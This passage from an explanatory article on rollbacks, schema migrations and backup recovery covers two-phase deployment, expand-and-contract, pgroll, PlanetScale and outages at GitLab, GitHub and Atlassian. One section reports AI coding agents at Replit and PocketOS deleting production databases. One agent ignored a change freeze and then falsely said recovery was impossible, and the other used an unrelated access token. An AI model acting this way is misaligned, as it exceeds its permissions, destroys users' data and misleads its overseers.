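Rolling back usually involves restarting the program, and restarting thousands of copies at once can send far more requests than usual to the systems behind them, because the copies start with empty caches and all their users reconnect. In one of Sillito and Kutomi's incidents, so many components were in a bad state that the responders had to restart the whole service, which temporarily disconnected millions of users. In another, engineers first deployed patches that limited the number of connections, to help the service get through its restart.

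An overloaded system may also stay overloaded after a rollback has removed the cause. Engineers call this a metastable failure. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026), a set of simulated incidents for testing AI agents, includes one in a hotel reservation application. The application's services time out after 50 milliseconds and retry each request up to 30 times. The simulation sends 3,000 requests a second, then briefly slows the processors. Requests start to time out, and the retries add to the load. If all the retries fail, each original request produces 31 attempts, for a total of up to 93,000 a second. The application can't answer any of them in time, so the retries continue after the processors are back to full speed.

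If a bad release had caused the slowdown, rolling it back would remove the trigger but leave the retries running. Responders would also need to reduce the load, for example by refusing some requests until the rest succeed. The rollback alone could end the outage only if it also restored more cautious retry settings.

### Incidents with no change to undo

Of Sillito and Kutomi's 30 incidents, 11 began when usage grew past some limit, such as the size of a cache or the capacity of a database, and six began with a failure in hardware or system software. No change to the system triggered any of these 17. Rolling back the latest release in such a case wastes time at best, and the old version may handle the load worse than the new one.

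Routine maintenance can also trigger an outage without a new release. Azure Front Door had another outage on 9 October 2025, three weeks before the larger one. According to *Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2025), a cleanup operation began at 07:30 UTC, and customers began having trouble 20 minutes later. At 09:04 engineers traced the crashes to a known bug. Automated restarts began four minutes later, and engineers worked by hand on the servers that did not recover. The outage lasted until 16:00. Rolling back to the previous release would have helped only if that release was older than the bug.

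The change that caused an incident may also be one that nobody can see. During an Azure outage on 23 July 2026, Microsoft stopped all physical work in the affected region but could not connect the outage to a recent repair job. Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on Azure Regional Outage from July 23, ’26* (2026) guesses that preparations for the repair set off the outage but failed, so the repair never took place and never appeared in the log of events. If so, engineers who searched the log for something that happened when the outage began would have found nothing.

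Looking for the most recent change can also mislead responders when the faulty one is older. On 30 September 2026, the gateways that connect companies' private networks to Azure began to fail. Microsoft's engineers moved traffic away, which helped only temporarily, then tried to add capacity but ran into limits in other services. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records that at 22:36 UTC the affected gateways automatically restored their connections from their last known good configurations. Engineers did not link the underlying problem to a performance change they had deployed earlier until 23:55, when they decided to roll it back. They began at 01:15 in a single region and checked the results there. Going region by region makes a rollback slower, but if the old version no longer works with the systems around it, as at Knight Capital, the damage is limited to one region.

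## Data formats and schema migrations that block a rollback

At Knight Capital, the old code was no longer safe to run because the orders reaching it had changed. A release can itself make the old code unsafe to run if the new version stores data in a form the old version cannot read, as in McKinley's cache example.

AWS has found this to be the most common reason its teams cannot roll back, though it gives no figures. One of its examples is a program that starts to compress data before saving it to disk. The new version works, but if the team later returns to the old version, perhaps because of an unrelated bug, the old code fails because it doesn't decompress the data.

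Errors can begin before a rollback, because most teams replace their servers a few at a time and both versions run side by side. In another AWS example, two servers send each other a heartbeat, a short signal that shows they are still running, every five seconds. A server that receives nothing in that time closes the connection. A developer changes one number to raise the interval to ten seconds. During the deployment, servers with the old code cut off servers with the new code, and a rollback mixes the two versions again.

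### Two-phase deployment

Amazon avoids these problems by splitting such a change into two deployments. AWS explains the technique with an imaginary service that saves its data as XML and needs to switch to JSON.

The first deployment, Prepare, installs a version that can read both XML and JSON but still writes XML, so customers notice no change. Once every server has this version, the second deployment, Activate, installs one that writes JSON.

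| Version | Reads | Writes | Safe rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| V1 | XML | XML | |
| V2 (Prepare) | XML and JSON | XML | To V1, if no JSON exists yet |
| V3 (Activate) | XML and JSON | JSON | To V2, but not to V1 |

After Prepare, the team can go back to V1 because all the stored data is still XML. After Activate, it can go back to V2, which reads both JSON and XML. It can't safely return to V1 once any V3 server has saved a JSON file. Going through V2 first doesn't help, because the JSON files remain and V1 can't read them.

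The general condition is easy to write down. Let R(v) be the set of formats that version v can read, W(v) the set it writes, and D the set of formats already in storage. A team can move from version v to version w, one server at a time, if

W(v) ⊆ R(w), W(w) ⊆ R(v) and D ⊆ R(w).

Each version must be able to read what the other writes, and the version that takes over must be able to read everything in storage. V1 and V2 meet this condition until JSON appears in storage, and V2 and V3 also meet it. V1 and V3 don't, because V3 writes JSON and V1 reads only XML. A team that merged the two phases would move straight from V1 to V3. Servers still on V1 would produce errors during the deployment, and after a rollback, none of the servers could read the JSON files V3 had written.

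For the heartbeat, Prepare lets every server wait ten seconds for a signal, and Activate then changes the interval between signals. Heartbeats leave nothing on disk, so the team can roll back completely, but only in two steps. It first returns every server to sending a signal every five seconds, and can then safely restore the original version.

The technique works only if every server has completed Prepare. Many deployment tools report success when a minimum number of servers are healthy, so one forgotten server could still be running V1 when the first JSON file appears. When Amazon changed the protocol used between a very large number of servers in its database service DynamoDB, the engineer coordinating the work checked at the end of each phase that the deployment had succeeded on every server.

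Amazon also usually waits a few days between the phases. The team can no longer undo Prepare after Activate, so this "bake period" gives it time to find out whether it needs to. After Activate, the software must keep reading XML until a background job has rewritten every old file as JSON, which AWS calls backfilling. Even then, the team can roll back a version that reads only JSON to V3 but not directly to V2, because V2 would start writing XML again while some servers could no longer read it.

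Smaller changes may not need two phases. Suppose a new version of the web shop adds a gift message to each saved order, and a server with the old code opens one of these orders to correct the address. If the old code discards fields it doesn't recognise, it saves the order without the gift message. Where feasible, Amazon's engineers therefore write code that keeps unknown fields when it saves data, so one deployment is enough. They also store the format's version number with the data.

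Google uses the same idea for Kubernetes. In *Introducing two-step control plane minor upgrades with rollback safety*, Fan and Zhou explain that upgrades of the control plane, the programs that manage a cluster, used to introduce new code and new features together, which made rolling back nearly impossible. Google's hosted Kubernetes service can now install the new code first and have it behave like the previous version for a period the operator sets, between six hours and seven days. When the period ends, the service automatically turns on the new features. After that, according to Google Cloud, the operator can't return to the previous minor version.

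A team can also convert the data backwards. Kubernetes keeps its desired state in a database called etcd, and before etcd 3.6 operators had no safe way to downgrade the data once a newer version had used it. Google Open Source Blog's *Empowering etcd Reliability* (2024) explains that the data file now contains a storage version, and etcd will not load a file from a version higher than its own. To go back, an operator has to start a downgrade process, which removes the newer fields from the file and stops the servers from using newer features. The old version can then run, but the data in the newer fields is lost.

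### Testing the way back

The heartbeat example shows why Amazon tests whether a change is safe to undo instead of relying on reading the code. In a test environment with simulated production traffic, its engineers deploy the change and then undo it, which AWS calls upgrade-downgrade testing. They first install the new version on about half the servers, so that both versions have to work together. Then they complete the deployment, and finally they roll back in the same stages. Each stage lasts long enough for every function and background job to run at least once.

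If one service writes data that another reads, the order in which they are upgraded or rolled back matters too. Amazon generally upgrades the readers before the writers, and when rolling back it downgrades the writers first.

AWS describes two test environments that failed to catch faults of this kind. One had a single server for each service. The other had several, but engineers updated them all at once to save time. The old and new versions never ran together in either environment, so the tests passed and the errors appeared in production.

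### What research on upgrade failures has found

*Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) examined 123 failures that happened only during upgrades, in eight open-source systems including the databases Cassandra and HBase and the file system HDFS. In 77 of the failures (63%), two versions of the software made different assumptions about the form or meaning of data. About 60% of these involved stored data and 40% involved network messages. A conflict over messages should usually end once all the servers run the same version, whether old or new, but stored data stays on the disk after a rollback and can still cause a conflict.

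An upgrade can block a rollback even if the upgrade itself fails. The researchers found a case in which Cassandra 4.0 fails to start because the database contains tables in an old storage format that it no longer supports. Before failing, it writes to its commit log, the file where Cassandra records changes to protect against crashes. An operator would naturally go back to the previous version, 3.11.4, but that version crashes too because it can't read the new log, so the operator can't start either version.

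We can't use the 63% as an estimate of how often data formats block a rollback. The researchers searched bug trackers for the word "upgrade", and they note that some users may have solved their problem by downgrading and never reported it. If so, failures that a rollback can't fix are overrepresented in the sample. Upgrade failures are also a small part of all failures. An earlier study that the paper cites found only seven in a random sample of 198. But upgrade failures tend to be serious. Of the 123 that the paper studied, 28% brought down the whole cluster, and 67% affected all or most users. In the Azure study by Liu, Lu and colleagues, conflicting assumptions about data formats caused 21% of the 112 incidents, but only some of those followed an upgrade.

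Of the 112 upgrade bugs with enough information to tell, 70 were found only after the new version was released. None of the bugs needed more than three servers to reproduce, close to 90% occurred every time under the right conditions, and more than 80% occurred between consecutive versions. This is good evidence for the kind of testing Amazon does, since a small test cluster and the previous release would have been enough to expose most of these bugs.

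Other format bugs are harder to find. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that fills a system with unusual data, upgrades it, and compares its output before and after. The tool found 15 previously unknown format bugs in the latest stable versions of Cassandra, HBase and HDFS. Six crashed the cluster and four lost or corrupted data. One bug appeared only if a user had dropped a column that contained data and then added a column with the same name but a different type. A version of the tool without its analysis of data formats failed to trigger this bug in 24 hours. Simulated customer traffic probably wouldn't trigger it either.

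Both studies concentrated on upgrades, and we know less about downgrades. But Han and colleagues also tested their tool on ten older bugs. One of these, in HDFS, appears on any downgrade, whatever data the system contains, so rehearsing a rollback once would have exposed it.

### Which schema migrations a team can undo

A database schema is also a data format, and the old and new code usually share it, so a schema migration changes it for both at once. How hard it is to roll back depends on what the migration does to existing data and on what data customers write afterwards.

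Additive migrations, such as adding a table, an index or an optional column, are usually harmless because the old code can ignore the addition. A required column with no default is an exception, because the old code will try to save rows without a value for it. Some migration tools can generate the reverse of an additive migration. Liquibase's *What change types can I use auto rollback with?* lists dropping the column as the automatic reverse of adding one, but this deletes everything customers have entered in the column since the release. Prisma, which makes another migration tool, warns in *rollbacks and recovery* that the deletion is permanent and advises developers to first copy any data they still need elsewhere. It is often simpler to roll back only the code and leave the new column in place.

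Other migrations lose no data but take some effort to reverse. If the team renames a column, the old code fails until someone changes the name back. If it widens a column, it can reverse the change only until someone uses the extra room. For example, if the shop raises the limit on its discount codes from 10 characters to 50 and then issues one with 14, it can't restore the old width without cutting that code short. DbSchema, which sells database design software, recommends searching for values that are too long before running a reverse script, because they can stop the script partway.

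The remaining migrations destroy information. A migration does this when it can turn two different old rows into the same new row, because no script can then work out the old row from the new one. If the shop merges its first-name and last-name columns, a customer with the first name "Mary Ann" and the last name "Evans" and one with the first name "Mary" and the last name "Ann Evans" both become "Mary Ann Evans". Narrowing a column from three decimal places to two turns both 4.996 and 5.004 into 5.00. Dropping a column is the extreme case, because rows that differed only in that column become identical.

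Many tools pair each migration, or "up" script, with a "down" script that should reverse it. If the shop drops its customers' phone numbers, the pair might look like this:

```sql
-- up
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone;

-- down
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN phone text;
```

The down script restores the column but leaves it empty in every row, even though the old code starts normally and the rollback seems to have worked. Sourcegraph, which makes a code search tool, says this may be acceptable if the column allows empty values and the old code can handle them. pg-flux, a migration tool for the PostgreSQL database, lists dropped tables, dropped columns and type changes among the operations that have no safe automatic reverse. The phone numbers can be recovered only from a copy, such as a backup, and AWS's *Migration Rollback Strategies* warns that restoring a snapshot can lose data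 and takes a long time for a large database.

Database engineers also use the word "rollback" for cancelling a transaction, which is a group of changes that take effect together or not at all. According to DbSchema, PostgreSQL and SQL Server can cancel a change to a table while the transaction is still open, whereas MySQL 8.4 makes each such change final immediately. Cancelling a transaction helps if the migration fails halfway, but not if it succeeds and the checkout starts producing errors ten minutes later.

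### Renaming a column in six steps

The shop's orders table has a column called `address`, which the team wants to rename `delivery_address` because it plans to add billing addresses. The database can do this with one command, but if the team runs it before deploying the new code, all three servers fail until they have that code. If the team runs it after deploying, the new code fails until the column is renamed.

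The usual solution is expand and contract, in which the team adds the new structure next to the old one, moves the code and data to it, and then removes the old one. In the table below, the original code uses only `address`.

| Step | Going back one step | Going back to the original code |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Add an empty `delivery_address` column | Safe, loses nothing | The original code is still running |
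| 2. Deploy code A, which writes to both columns and reads `address` | Safe, loses nothing | Safe, loses nothing |
| 3. Copy the addresses of older orders into the new column | Safe, loses nothing | Safe, loses nothing |
| 4. Deploy code B, which reads `delivery_address` and still writes to both | Safe, loses nothing | Safe, loses nothing |
| 5. Deploy code C, which uses only `delivery_address` | Safe, loses nothing | **Point of no return:** orders placed since this step have no address |
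| 6. Drop `address` | The team has to recreate the column and refill it | The original code fails |

All three servers must have code A before the copying in step 3 begins. Otherwise a server with the original code could change an address that the job has already copied, and the new column would keep the old address. Returning to the original code after step 3 loses no data, but the new column goes out of date in the same way. Before trying again, the team has to recopy every row where the columns differ, not just those where the new column is empty.

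Rolling back to the original code becomes unsafe at step 5, when code C saves its first order without filling in `address`. After a rollback, the warehouse would print labels without an address for the newest orders. The team could copy the addresses back from the other column, but someone would have to realise this during the outage. If the database requires every order to have an `address`, the team has to lift that requirement before step 5, or code C won't be able to save orders.

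After step 6, code C is the oldest version that works, because code A and code B write to a column that no longer exists. The addresses survive only because this is a rename and the new column has the same contents. If the shop were removing a column altogether, this step would delete its contents.

Combining steps can make a rollback lose data. *Schema changes and the power of expand-contract with pgroll*, from the PostgreSQL hosting company Xata, describes the pattern in three stages, and in the last one the application switches to using only the new column. For the shop, this could mean going straight from code A to code C, which would save a deployment. But code A reads `address`, and code C no longer writes to it, so rolling back even one version would lose the newest addresses. This would be the same mistake as merging Prepare and Activate.

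### Tools that postpone the point of no return

pgroll is an open-source tool that automates much of this work for PostgreSQL. According to Xata's *pgroll*, it relies on views, which are stored queries that look like ordinary tables to a program. The old and new versions of the application each get their own set of views, which show only the columns and names that version expects.

The command `start` begins a migration. If a change would break the old code, pgroll adds a new column, copies the existing data into it in batches, and sets up triggers, which are small routines that the database runs whenever someone writes to the table. The triggers copy every write in either column to the other, so both versions of the application can run at the same time, and a rename takes one code deployment instead of three. `rollback` removes the new structure and leaves the old one as it was, while `complete`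 removes the old structure. Neon, another PostgreSQL host, also describes rollback as something a team does while a migration is active. The team can therefore roll back until it runs `complete`, which can be days or weeks after the deployment.

In *Introducing pgroll*, Pérez-Aradros Herce gives the example of a review column that developers no longer want to allow to be empty. pgroll uses a function the developers supply to fill in the missing values in a new column, but leaves them empty in the original. The team can therefore return to the original data until it completes the migration. After that, it may be unable to tell filled-in reviews from genuine ones.

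pgroll can't recover information that nobody ever entered. While the team is dropping the `phone` column, for instance, the new code saves customers without phone numbers, and the old code may not accept that. As a discussion among users of pgroll explains, developers can supply an expression that fills in a value for the old code. If the shop then rolls back, its existing customers still have their phone numbers, but anyone who signed up in the meantime has a placeholder.

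PlanetScale, which hosts databases based on MySQL, keeps the old table instead. Guevara and Noach, in *Behind the scenes*, explain how this works using a migration that drops the column `title` from a table of users:

1. PlanetScale creates an empty copy of the table and drops the column from the copy.
2. It fills the copy with the existing rows and keeps applying new changes until the two tables match.
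3. It briefly holds back all writes and swaps the tables, so that the application now uses the one without `title`.
4. It continues to copy new writes, but in the other direction, from the new table to the old one.

To undo the migration, PlanetScale swaps the tables again. This takes seconds because the old table is already up to date, and it still contains the titles. In the example, a user called Savannah signed up between the two swaps and has no title afterwards, but somebody can add one by hand.

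The main limit is time. According to PlanetScale's *Deploy requests*, a team can revert a migration for up to 30 minutes, after which it becomes permanent. That is enough time if the whole site goes down at once, but the web shop didn't discover its forty wrong delivery charges until the next morning. Amazon's bake period of a few days would have been long enough.

PlanetScale's revert also depends on what customers have written since the migration. If the migration added a column, reverting it deletes the column's contents. If it widened a column and somebody has stored a longer value, the revert may fail because PlanetScale won't cut the value short. The revert may also fail if the migration removed a rule against duplicate values and customers have since added some. Teams can also choose an "instant" deployment, which skips the copying process and can't be reverted.

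pgroll makes the old and new structures available at the same time, while PlanetScale switches from one to the other all at once. A team that uses PlanetScale to rename a column still has to write code that works before and after the switch, so it needs most of the six steps.

### What the extra safety costs

Renaming the address column properly took three code deployments, two schema changes and a data copy, while a careless team would have used one command and one deployment. If the shop waits three days after each code deployment, the old column stays for at least nine days. Meanwhile, developers who work on addresses have to remember that there are two columns and which one the current code reads. Each deployment also creates another period when two versions run together, and some of the failures that Zhang and colleagues studied occur only then. Each step is safer than the one-step rename,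 but the extra steps give the team more chances to make a mistake.

Writing everything twice is easy when both columns belong to the same row, because one command can update both. It is harder when a team moves data to another database, because one write can succeed while the other fails, and then somebody has to find and repair the differences. Automated tools have drawbacks too. pgroll's triggers add work to every write, and its developers regularly measure how many rows per second a table can accept with and without them. To add a constraint that covers several columns, pgroll duplicates and refills all of them, according to Xata's *pgroll 0.8.0 update*. PlanetScale's method needs room for a second copy of the table. Teams that use down scripts instead have more code to maintain, and Redgate's *Rollback guidance* points out that they have to review and test it before it goes to production.

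These difficulties lead some teams to leave migrations unfinished. Pérez-Aradros Herce writes that many developers avoid complex migrations and only add to the schema, so unused columns pile up and useful constraints are missing. That keeps rollbacks easy, but new developers have to work out which of two similar columns is the real one.

Whether the extra work is worthwhile depends on the size of the service. With the illustrative numbers used earlier, being able to roll back shortens the expected outage from 75 minutes to 25. If one in twenty releases with a format change needs a rollback, the extra work saves an average of 2.5 minutes of outage per release. That is worth a few days of waiting for Amazon, but it might not be for a small web shop. A small team has a better reason to do the work, which is to avoid damaging its data. Without it, an engineer who doesn't know that the old code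 is no longer safe may follow the usual rule and roll back anyway.

A small shop also has a simpler option for some migrations. It can close for five minutes at night, rename the column, deploy the new code and reopen. Xata rejects this "big bang" approach because of the downtime, but closing ensures that two versions never run together. A rename loses no information, so the shop can reverse it by closing again and restoring the old name. If the shop is merging two name columns, closing makes the deployment safe but not the rollback, because merged names can't be split reliably. The shop would do better to keep the two old columns for a few weeks after the release. They take up little space and preserve the original names of every customer who had an account before the change.

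## Deleted data and recovery from backups

Suppose someone at the web shop runs a cleanup script on the wrong database at 15:00 and deletes the orders table. The team has to restore the table from the backup copy of the database that the shop saves every night at 02:00.

Restoring from a backup is much less convenient than the shop's four-minute rollback of the checkout. Copying a large database back can take hours. As with the wrong delivery charges, the backup also lacks the good orders placed in the thirteen hours since the shop saved it.

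The problem grows if the shop stays open. Suppose the script deletes only the orders with gift messages, and nobody notices until 17:00. By then customers have placed two more hours of orders, which a simple restore would erase. These orders are later writes, meaning legitimate changes made after the faulty action. In the earlier model comparing rolling back with fixing forward, r is now hours instead of minutes, and h, the chance of doing damage, is close to 100% because restoring a busy database almost always erases something.

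The team can keep writes made after the backup by restoring it into a second database and copying only the missing orders into the live one. This works for orders that nobody has acted on since the deletion. But a customer who saw her order disappear may have placed it again, and will get two parcels unless somebody spots the duplicate.

### Recovery objectives and point-in-time recovery

Companies usually set two recovery targets, which Atlassian (2022) explains in its review of a large outage. The recovery point objective (RPO) limits how much recent data a restore may lose, measured in time. The recovery time objective (RTO) limits how long the restore may take. With one backup a night, the shop can't promise an RPO below 24 hours, and if faults are equally likely at any hour, it will lose 12 hours of orders on average. Its RTO depends mainly on the size of the database and the speed of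 the disks. Copying 500 GB at 100 MB a second takes about 83 minutes, and checking the result takes additional time.

How long a company keeps its backups also matters, because a deletion can go unnoticed. Railway, which hosts applications and databases, offers three backup schedules. According to Railway's *Backups*, it keeps daily backups for 6 days, weekly ones for 27 and monthly ones for 89. A customer who uses all three and discovers a deletion within five days can always find a backup made less than a day before it. After that, the most recent backup from before the deletion may be up to a week older than the deletion. After 20 days it may be up to a month older, and after 59 days there may be no such backup left.

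Point-in-time recovery makes the RPO much shorter. Many databases write every change to a log before applying it to the tables, mainly to recover from crashes. If the shop also saves this log somewhere safe, it can restore the 02:00 backup, replay the logged changes in order, and stop just before 15:00. It loses only the changes that had not reached the saved log, typically seconds or minutes of work. The replay adds recovery time, so teams that want a short RTO still need frequent full backups.

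This doesn't solve the problem of later writes. Replaying the log past 15:00 repeats the deletion. Skipping the deletion and replaying the rest is risky because later changes may depend on the deletion. For example, deleting an order may have released an item that the shop then sold to someone else.

A company can restore data only as far back as its backups go. Atlassian keeps 30 days of backups. Replit, a platform on which people build software by giving instructions to an AI agent, keeps 7 or 28 days for live databases, depending on the customer's plan. Replit's *Data recovery* warns that restoring the database doesn't restore the code, and vice versa. A customer who restores only the data may have new code and an old schema, the reverse of the mismatch described in the previous section.

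### Three recoveries by human engineers

GitLab and GitHub host software projects, and Atlassian makes tools for managing them. All three have had to restore databases from copies. The figures below come from GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018) and Atlassian's review.

| Outage | Recent data lost | Time until service was back to normal |
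|---|---|---|
| GitLab, January 2017 | About six hours of changes | About 18 hours |
| GitHub, October 2018 | None, but staff had to reconcile a few seconds of writes | 24 hours 11 minutes |
| Atlassian, April 2022 | At most five minutes for most customers | 3 to 14 days, depending on the customer |

GitLab's outage began during a database repair. The service had a primary database server and a secondary that copied it. Heavy load had stopped the copying, and to restart it an engineer had to empty the secondary's data directory. At about 23:30 UTC the engineer emptied the primary's instead. The engineer noticed the mistake within a second or two, but 300 GB had already been deleted.

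GitLab then looked for its backups and found that the nightly ones did not exist. The export program was an older version than the database and had stopped with an error every time. The receiving server rejected the program's warning emails because they lacked the right authentication. GitLab had not turned on disk snapshots for the database servers because staff assumed that the other backups were enough. Point-in-time recovery was impossible because GitLab didn't archive the database log. The secondary database was already empty.

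GitLab restored its data from a copy that an engineer had made at 17:20 to try out a load-balancing tool. Without it, GitLab would have had to use the previous night's copy and would have lost almost 24 hours of data. The company estimates that it still lost about 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 user accounts. The copy was in a test environment with cheap disks limited to about 60 megabits a second, so moving it to production took around 18 hours.

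The restored database no longer matched data stored outside it. GitLab stores code separately, so some projects still had their code but no entry in the database. Staff recreated these projects in a basic form, without their issues or merge requests. They also added 100,000 to the counters that number new records, so that no new record could reuse a lost record's number.

Atlassian had much better backups, but its recovery took far longer. On 5 April 2022, one team ran a script for another team that wanted to delete an outdated app from customers' sites. The list it had received contained the identifiers of whole sites instead of the app, and the deletion interface accepted either kind of identifier without a warning. An earlier run on 30 sites had worked because that list was correct. In 23 minutes, the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers. Atlassian's monitoring didn't detect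 the problem because the sites were deleted through the normal process, and the company learned of it from a customer.

Atlassian met its one-hour RPO but missed its RTO because each of its databases holds data from many customers. Rolling a whole database back to the morning of 5 April would have erased everything written since then by customers whose sites were still running, so engineers had to extract the deleted sites' data piece by piece. They had done this for single sites before but never for hundreds.

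Atlassian's initial method created a new site for each deleted one, with new identifiers, and then corrected every record that still contained the old identifiers. It had about 70 steps, took 48 hours per batch, and would have needed three weeks to restore everyone. On the fifth day, engineers proposed restoring the old records with their old identifiers, which removed more than half of the steps and cut the 48 hours to about 12. They restored 771 of the 883 sites that way. The script had also deleted the contact details of the sites' administrators, so Atlassian couldn't easily tell them what had happened.

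Maintenance work at GitHub cut the connection to its main data centre on the US East Coast for 43 seconds, and an automatic system responded by making the West Coast databases the primaries. The East Coast databases had accepted a few seconds of writes that had not reached the West. By the time engineers understood the situation, the West had accepted nearly 40 minutes of writes that were missing in the East, so neither side had a complete copy, even though nobody had deleted anything.

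Switching straight back to the East would have been the usual rollback and would probably have ended the slowdown quickly, but it would have discarded the later writes in the West. GitHub chose to keep those writes and accept a longer outage. In the meantime, many users couldn't use the site because programs on the East Coast had to wait for a database on the other side of the country. Engineers restored the East Coast databases from backups and let them catch up with the West before switching back.

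GitHub made backups every four hours and tested restoring them at least daily, but it had never had to rebuild an entire cluster. Transferring and unpacking several terabytes from off-site storage took hours. The few seconds of East Coast writes survived in the databases' logs. One of the busiest clusters had 954 such writes, and staff had to work out which they could merge automatically and which they had to ask users about. Accepting a day-long delay to preserve users' data was sensible, because GitHub could end the delay later but could not have recreated 40 minutes of other people's work.

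### Two deletions by AI agents

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit's agent. Nine days into the project, the agent deleted a database with records of 1,206 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on changes, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings to the agent in capital letters, but the platform had no way to enforce the freeze. Replit also used the same database for development and for the live app, so an agent doing development work could delete the real records.

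The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but it was wrong, and Lemkin recovered the data himself (Fortune, 2025). The Stack (2025) points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. It also doubts that such a new test project should be called production. According to SaaStr, the agent had no access to that documentation, so it may have made up its answer. Its later explanation that it had "panicked" is weak evidence, because a language model can produce a plausible account of its behaviour even when the account is false.

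A wrong answer about recovery can do damage, because a team that believes its data is gone may start re-entering everything by hand, which creates later writes, or wait until the saved history has expired. After the incident, Replit began giving each app separate development and live databases. It also announced a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

The second case was more serious because other businesses depended on the data. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the incident to 24 April 2026. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's test environment. According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Crane, the agent ran into a login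 problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's host. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to send a single command, which deleted the volume and the production database on it in nine seconds.

PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token gave full access to the account. Crane complains that Railway had no narrower tokens. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab replies that it did, but admits that the token creation process didn't make the choice clear. Railway stored a volume's backups in the same volume, so the backups appeared to be gone too. The newest backup that Crane could find was three months old. PocketOS restored it, and Crane spent Saturday helping customers reconstruct their bookings from payment records, calendars and emails while people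 arrived to collect their cars.

Crane published this account about 30 hours after the deletion, when nobody at PocketOS knew whether the data still existed, and it drew more than 6.8 million views. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, reports that Railway restored the data by the end of that weekend, within 30 minutes of its chief executive contacting Crane. Railway keeps off-site "disaster backups" for every customer, and the agent's command had not touched them. Both companies confirmed the recovery, and Abdelwahab writes that PocketOS has all its data back. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) is more cautious, describing the data as recovered "apparently in full".

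So the lasting loss was probably small, but there was still an outage, mostly because people didn't know that a good backup existed. In the meantime, PocketOS had been running on the three-month-old copy. Any bookings that customers entered there were later writes that somebody would have had to carry over to the recovered database.

### How common such deletions are

These cases don't show how often agents delete production data, because we don't know how many agents have access to live databases or what share of their mistakes becomes public. If agents had worked on live databases a million times in the period, the two known deletions would give a rate of two in a million. If only one deletion in 500 became known, the actual rate would be one in a thousand. Lemkin and Crane both posted about their cases to large audiences, but a developer who restores a table in ten minutes has little reason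 to do the same.

Records of known cases can also be out of date. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, lists "significant data loss". A researcher who used such entries to count cases of permanent loss would include PocketOS by mistake.

The cases also don't show that agents are worse than people. Abdelwahab thinks they are in one respect, because a person who notices a mistake stops and asks for help, whereas an agent tends to carry on. GitLab's engineer did stop, but this is one example, and Railway has no published figures for either group. The mistakes were similar in that each system carried out a valid command on the wrong target. GitLab's engineer was on the wrong server, Atlassian's script had the wrong identifiers, and both agents deleted live data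 while doing development work.

### Soft deletion and delayed purging

This suggests a remedy that works for people and agents alike, which is to make the ordinary delete command recoverable. With soft deletion, the system marks a record as deleted and hides it, but keeps the contents. The shop could do this with an extra column:

```sql
-- delete
UPDATE orders SET deleted_at = now() WHERE id = 4711;

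-- undo
UPDATE orders SET deleted_at = NULL WHERE id = 4711;
```

Undoing a soft deletion, which marks a record as deleted without erasing it, takes seconds and leaves every other record alone. Later writes to those records survive, which is the main advantage over restoring a backup. After its outage, Atlassian decided to require soft deletion for all customer data. Soft deletion would also have helped GitLab earlier on the evening of its own outage, when part of the load on its database came from a job permanently removing an employee's account, which a troll had reported for abuse.

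Soft deletion makes the program more complicated because every query has to leave out the marked rows. If a developer forgets this once, cancelled orders turn up in the warehouse's list. Undoing a deletion can also fail. If a customer deletes her account and then opens a new one with the same email address, the shop can't restore the old account without breaking the rule that each address belongs to one account. Soft deletion also protects only against deletions that go through the program. It would not have saved GitLab's data directory or PocketOS's volume, because those deletions removed the underlying storage.

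Even a soft deletion can cause an outage, since customers lose access to whatever it hides. Atlassian therefore treats large soft deletions as risky. It requires staff to test the rollback beforehand, try the deletion on Atlassian's own sites, and then extend it to customers in stages.

Delayed purging sets a waiting period before the system removes the marked data. Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours when the PocketOS agent deleted one, but the programming interface that the agent used deleted them at once. Railway has since added the same delay to the interface, and it also delays the deletion of the backups. In a November follow-up, Atlassian (2022) announced a delay for site deletions and reported that it had reduced the number of services allowed to delete anything.

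The delay before deleted data is erased has to be longer than the time people need to notice the deletion. If someone deletes a volume at 17:00 on Friday and the team finds out at 09:00 on Monday, 64 hours later, a 48-hour delay has already run out. A longer delay needs more storage. If a company deletes 1% of its data each day, a two-day delay adds about 2% to its storage and a thirty-day delay about 30%. For most small companies this is cheap compared with an outage, but it may not be for a service that creates and deletes large temporary files all day.

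### Separate backups and rehearsed restores

A delay before permanent deletion doesn't protect against a person or agent with permission to purge immediately. Backups therefore need different credentials from the data, so that no single token can delete both. PocketOS got its data back because Railway had copies that PocketOS's token couldn't access. Atlassian's backups are immutable, so nobody can change or delete them during the 30 days it keeps them.

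Keeping backups separate from the live data slows recovery, as GitHub found when it had to fetch terabytes from off-site storage. Separate backups also take up more space. A customer who uses all of Railway's schedules has about a dozen backups at any time. If each were a full copy, they would need about twelve times the storage of the live data, so many companies, including Atlassian, mix full backups with incremental ones that contain only what has changed. Every copy also holds customers' personal data, which the company has to protect as carefully as the original.

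Teams also need to practise restoring. GitLab had not tested its backups because nobody was responsible for them, and a single attempt to restore one would have shown that the storage folder was empty. It later planned automated restore tests, began taking hourly snapshots and decided to appoint an owner for data durability. Restore tests take staff time and require spare machines large enough to hold the database. They also have to resemble a real recovery. GitHub and Atlassian both tested restores regularly, but neither had practised one on the scale it eventually needed.

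### When the law requires deletion

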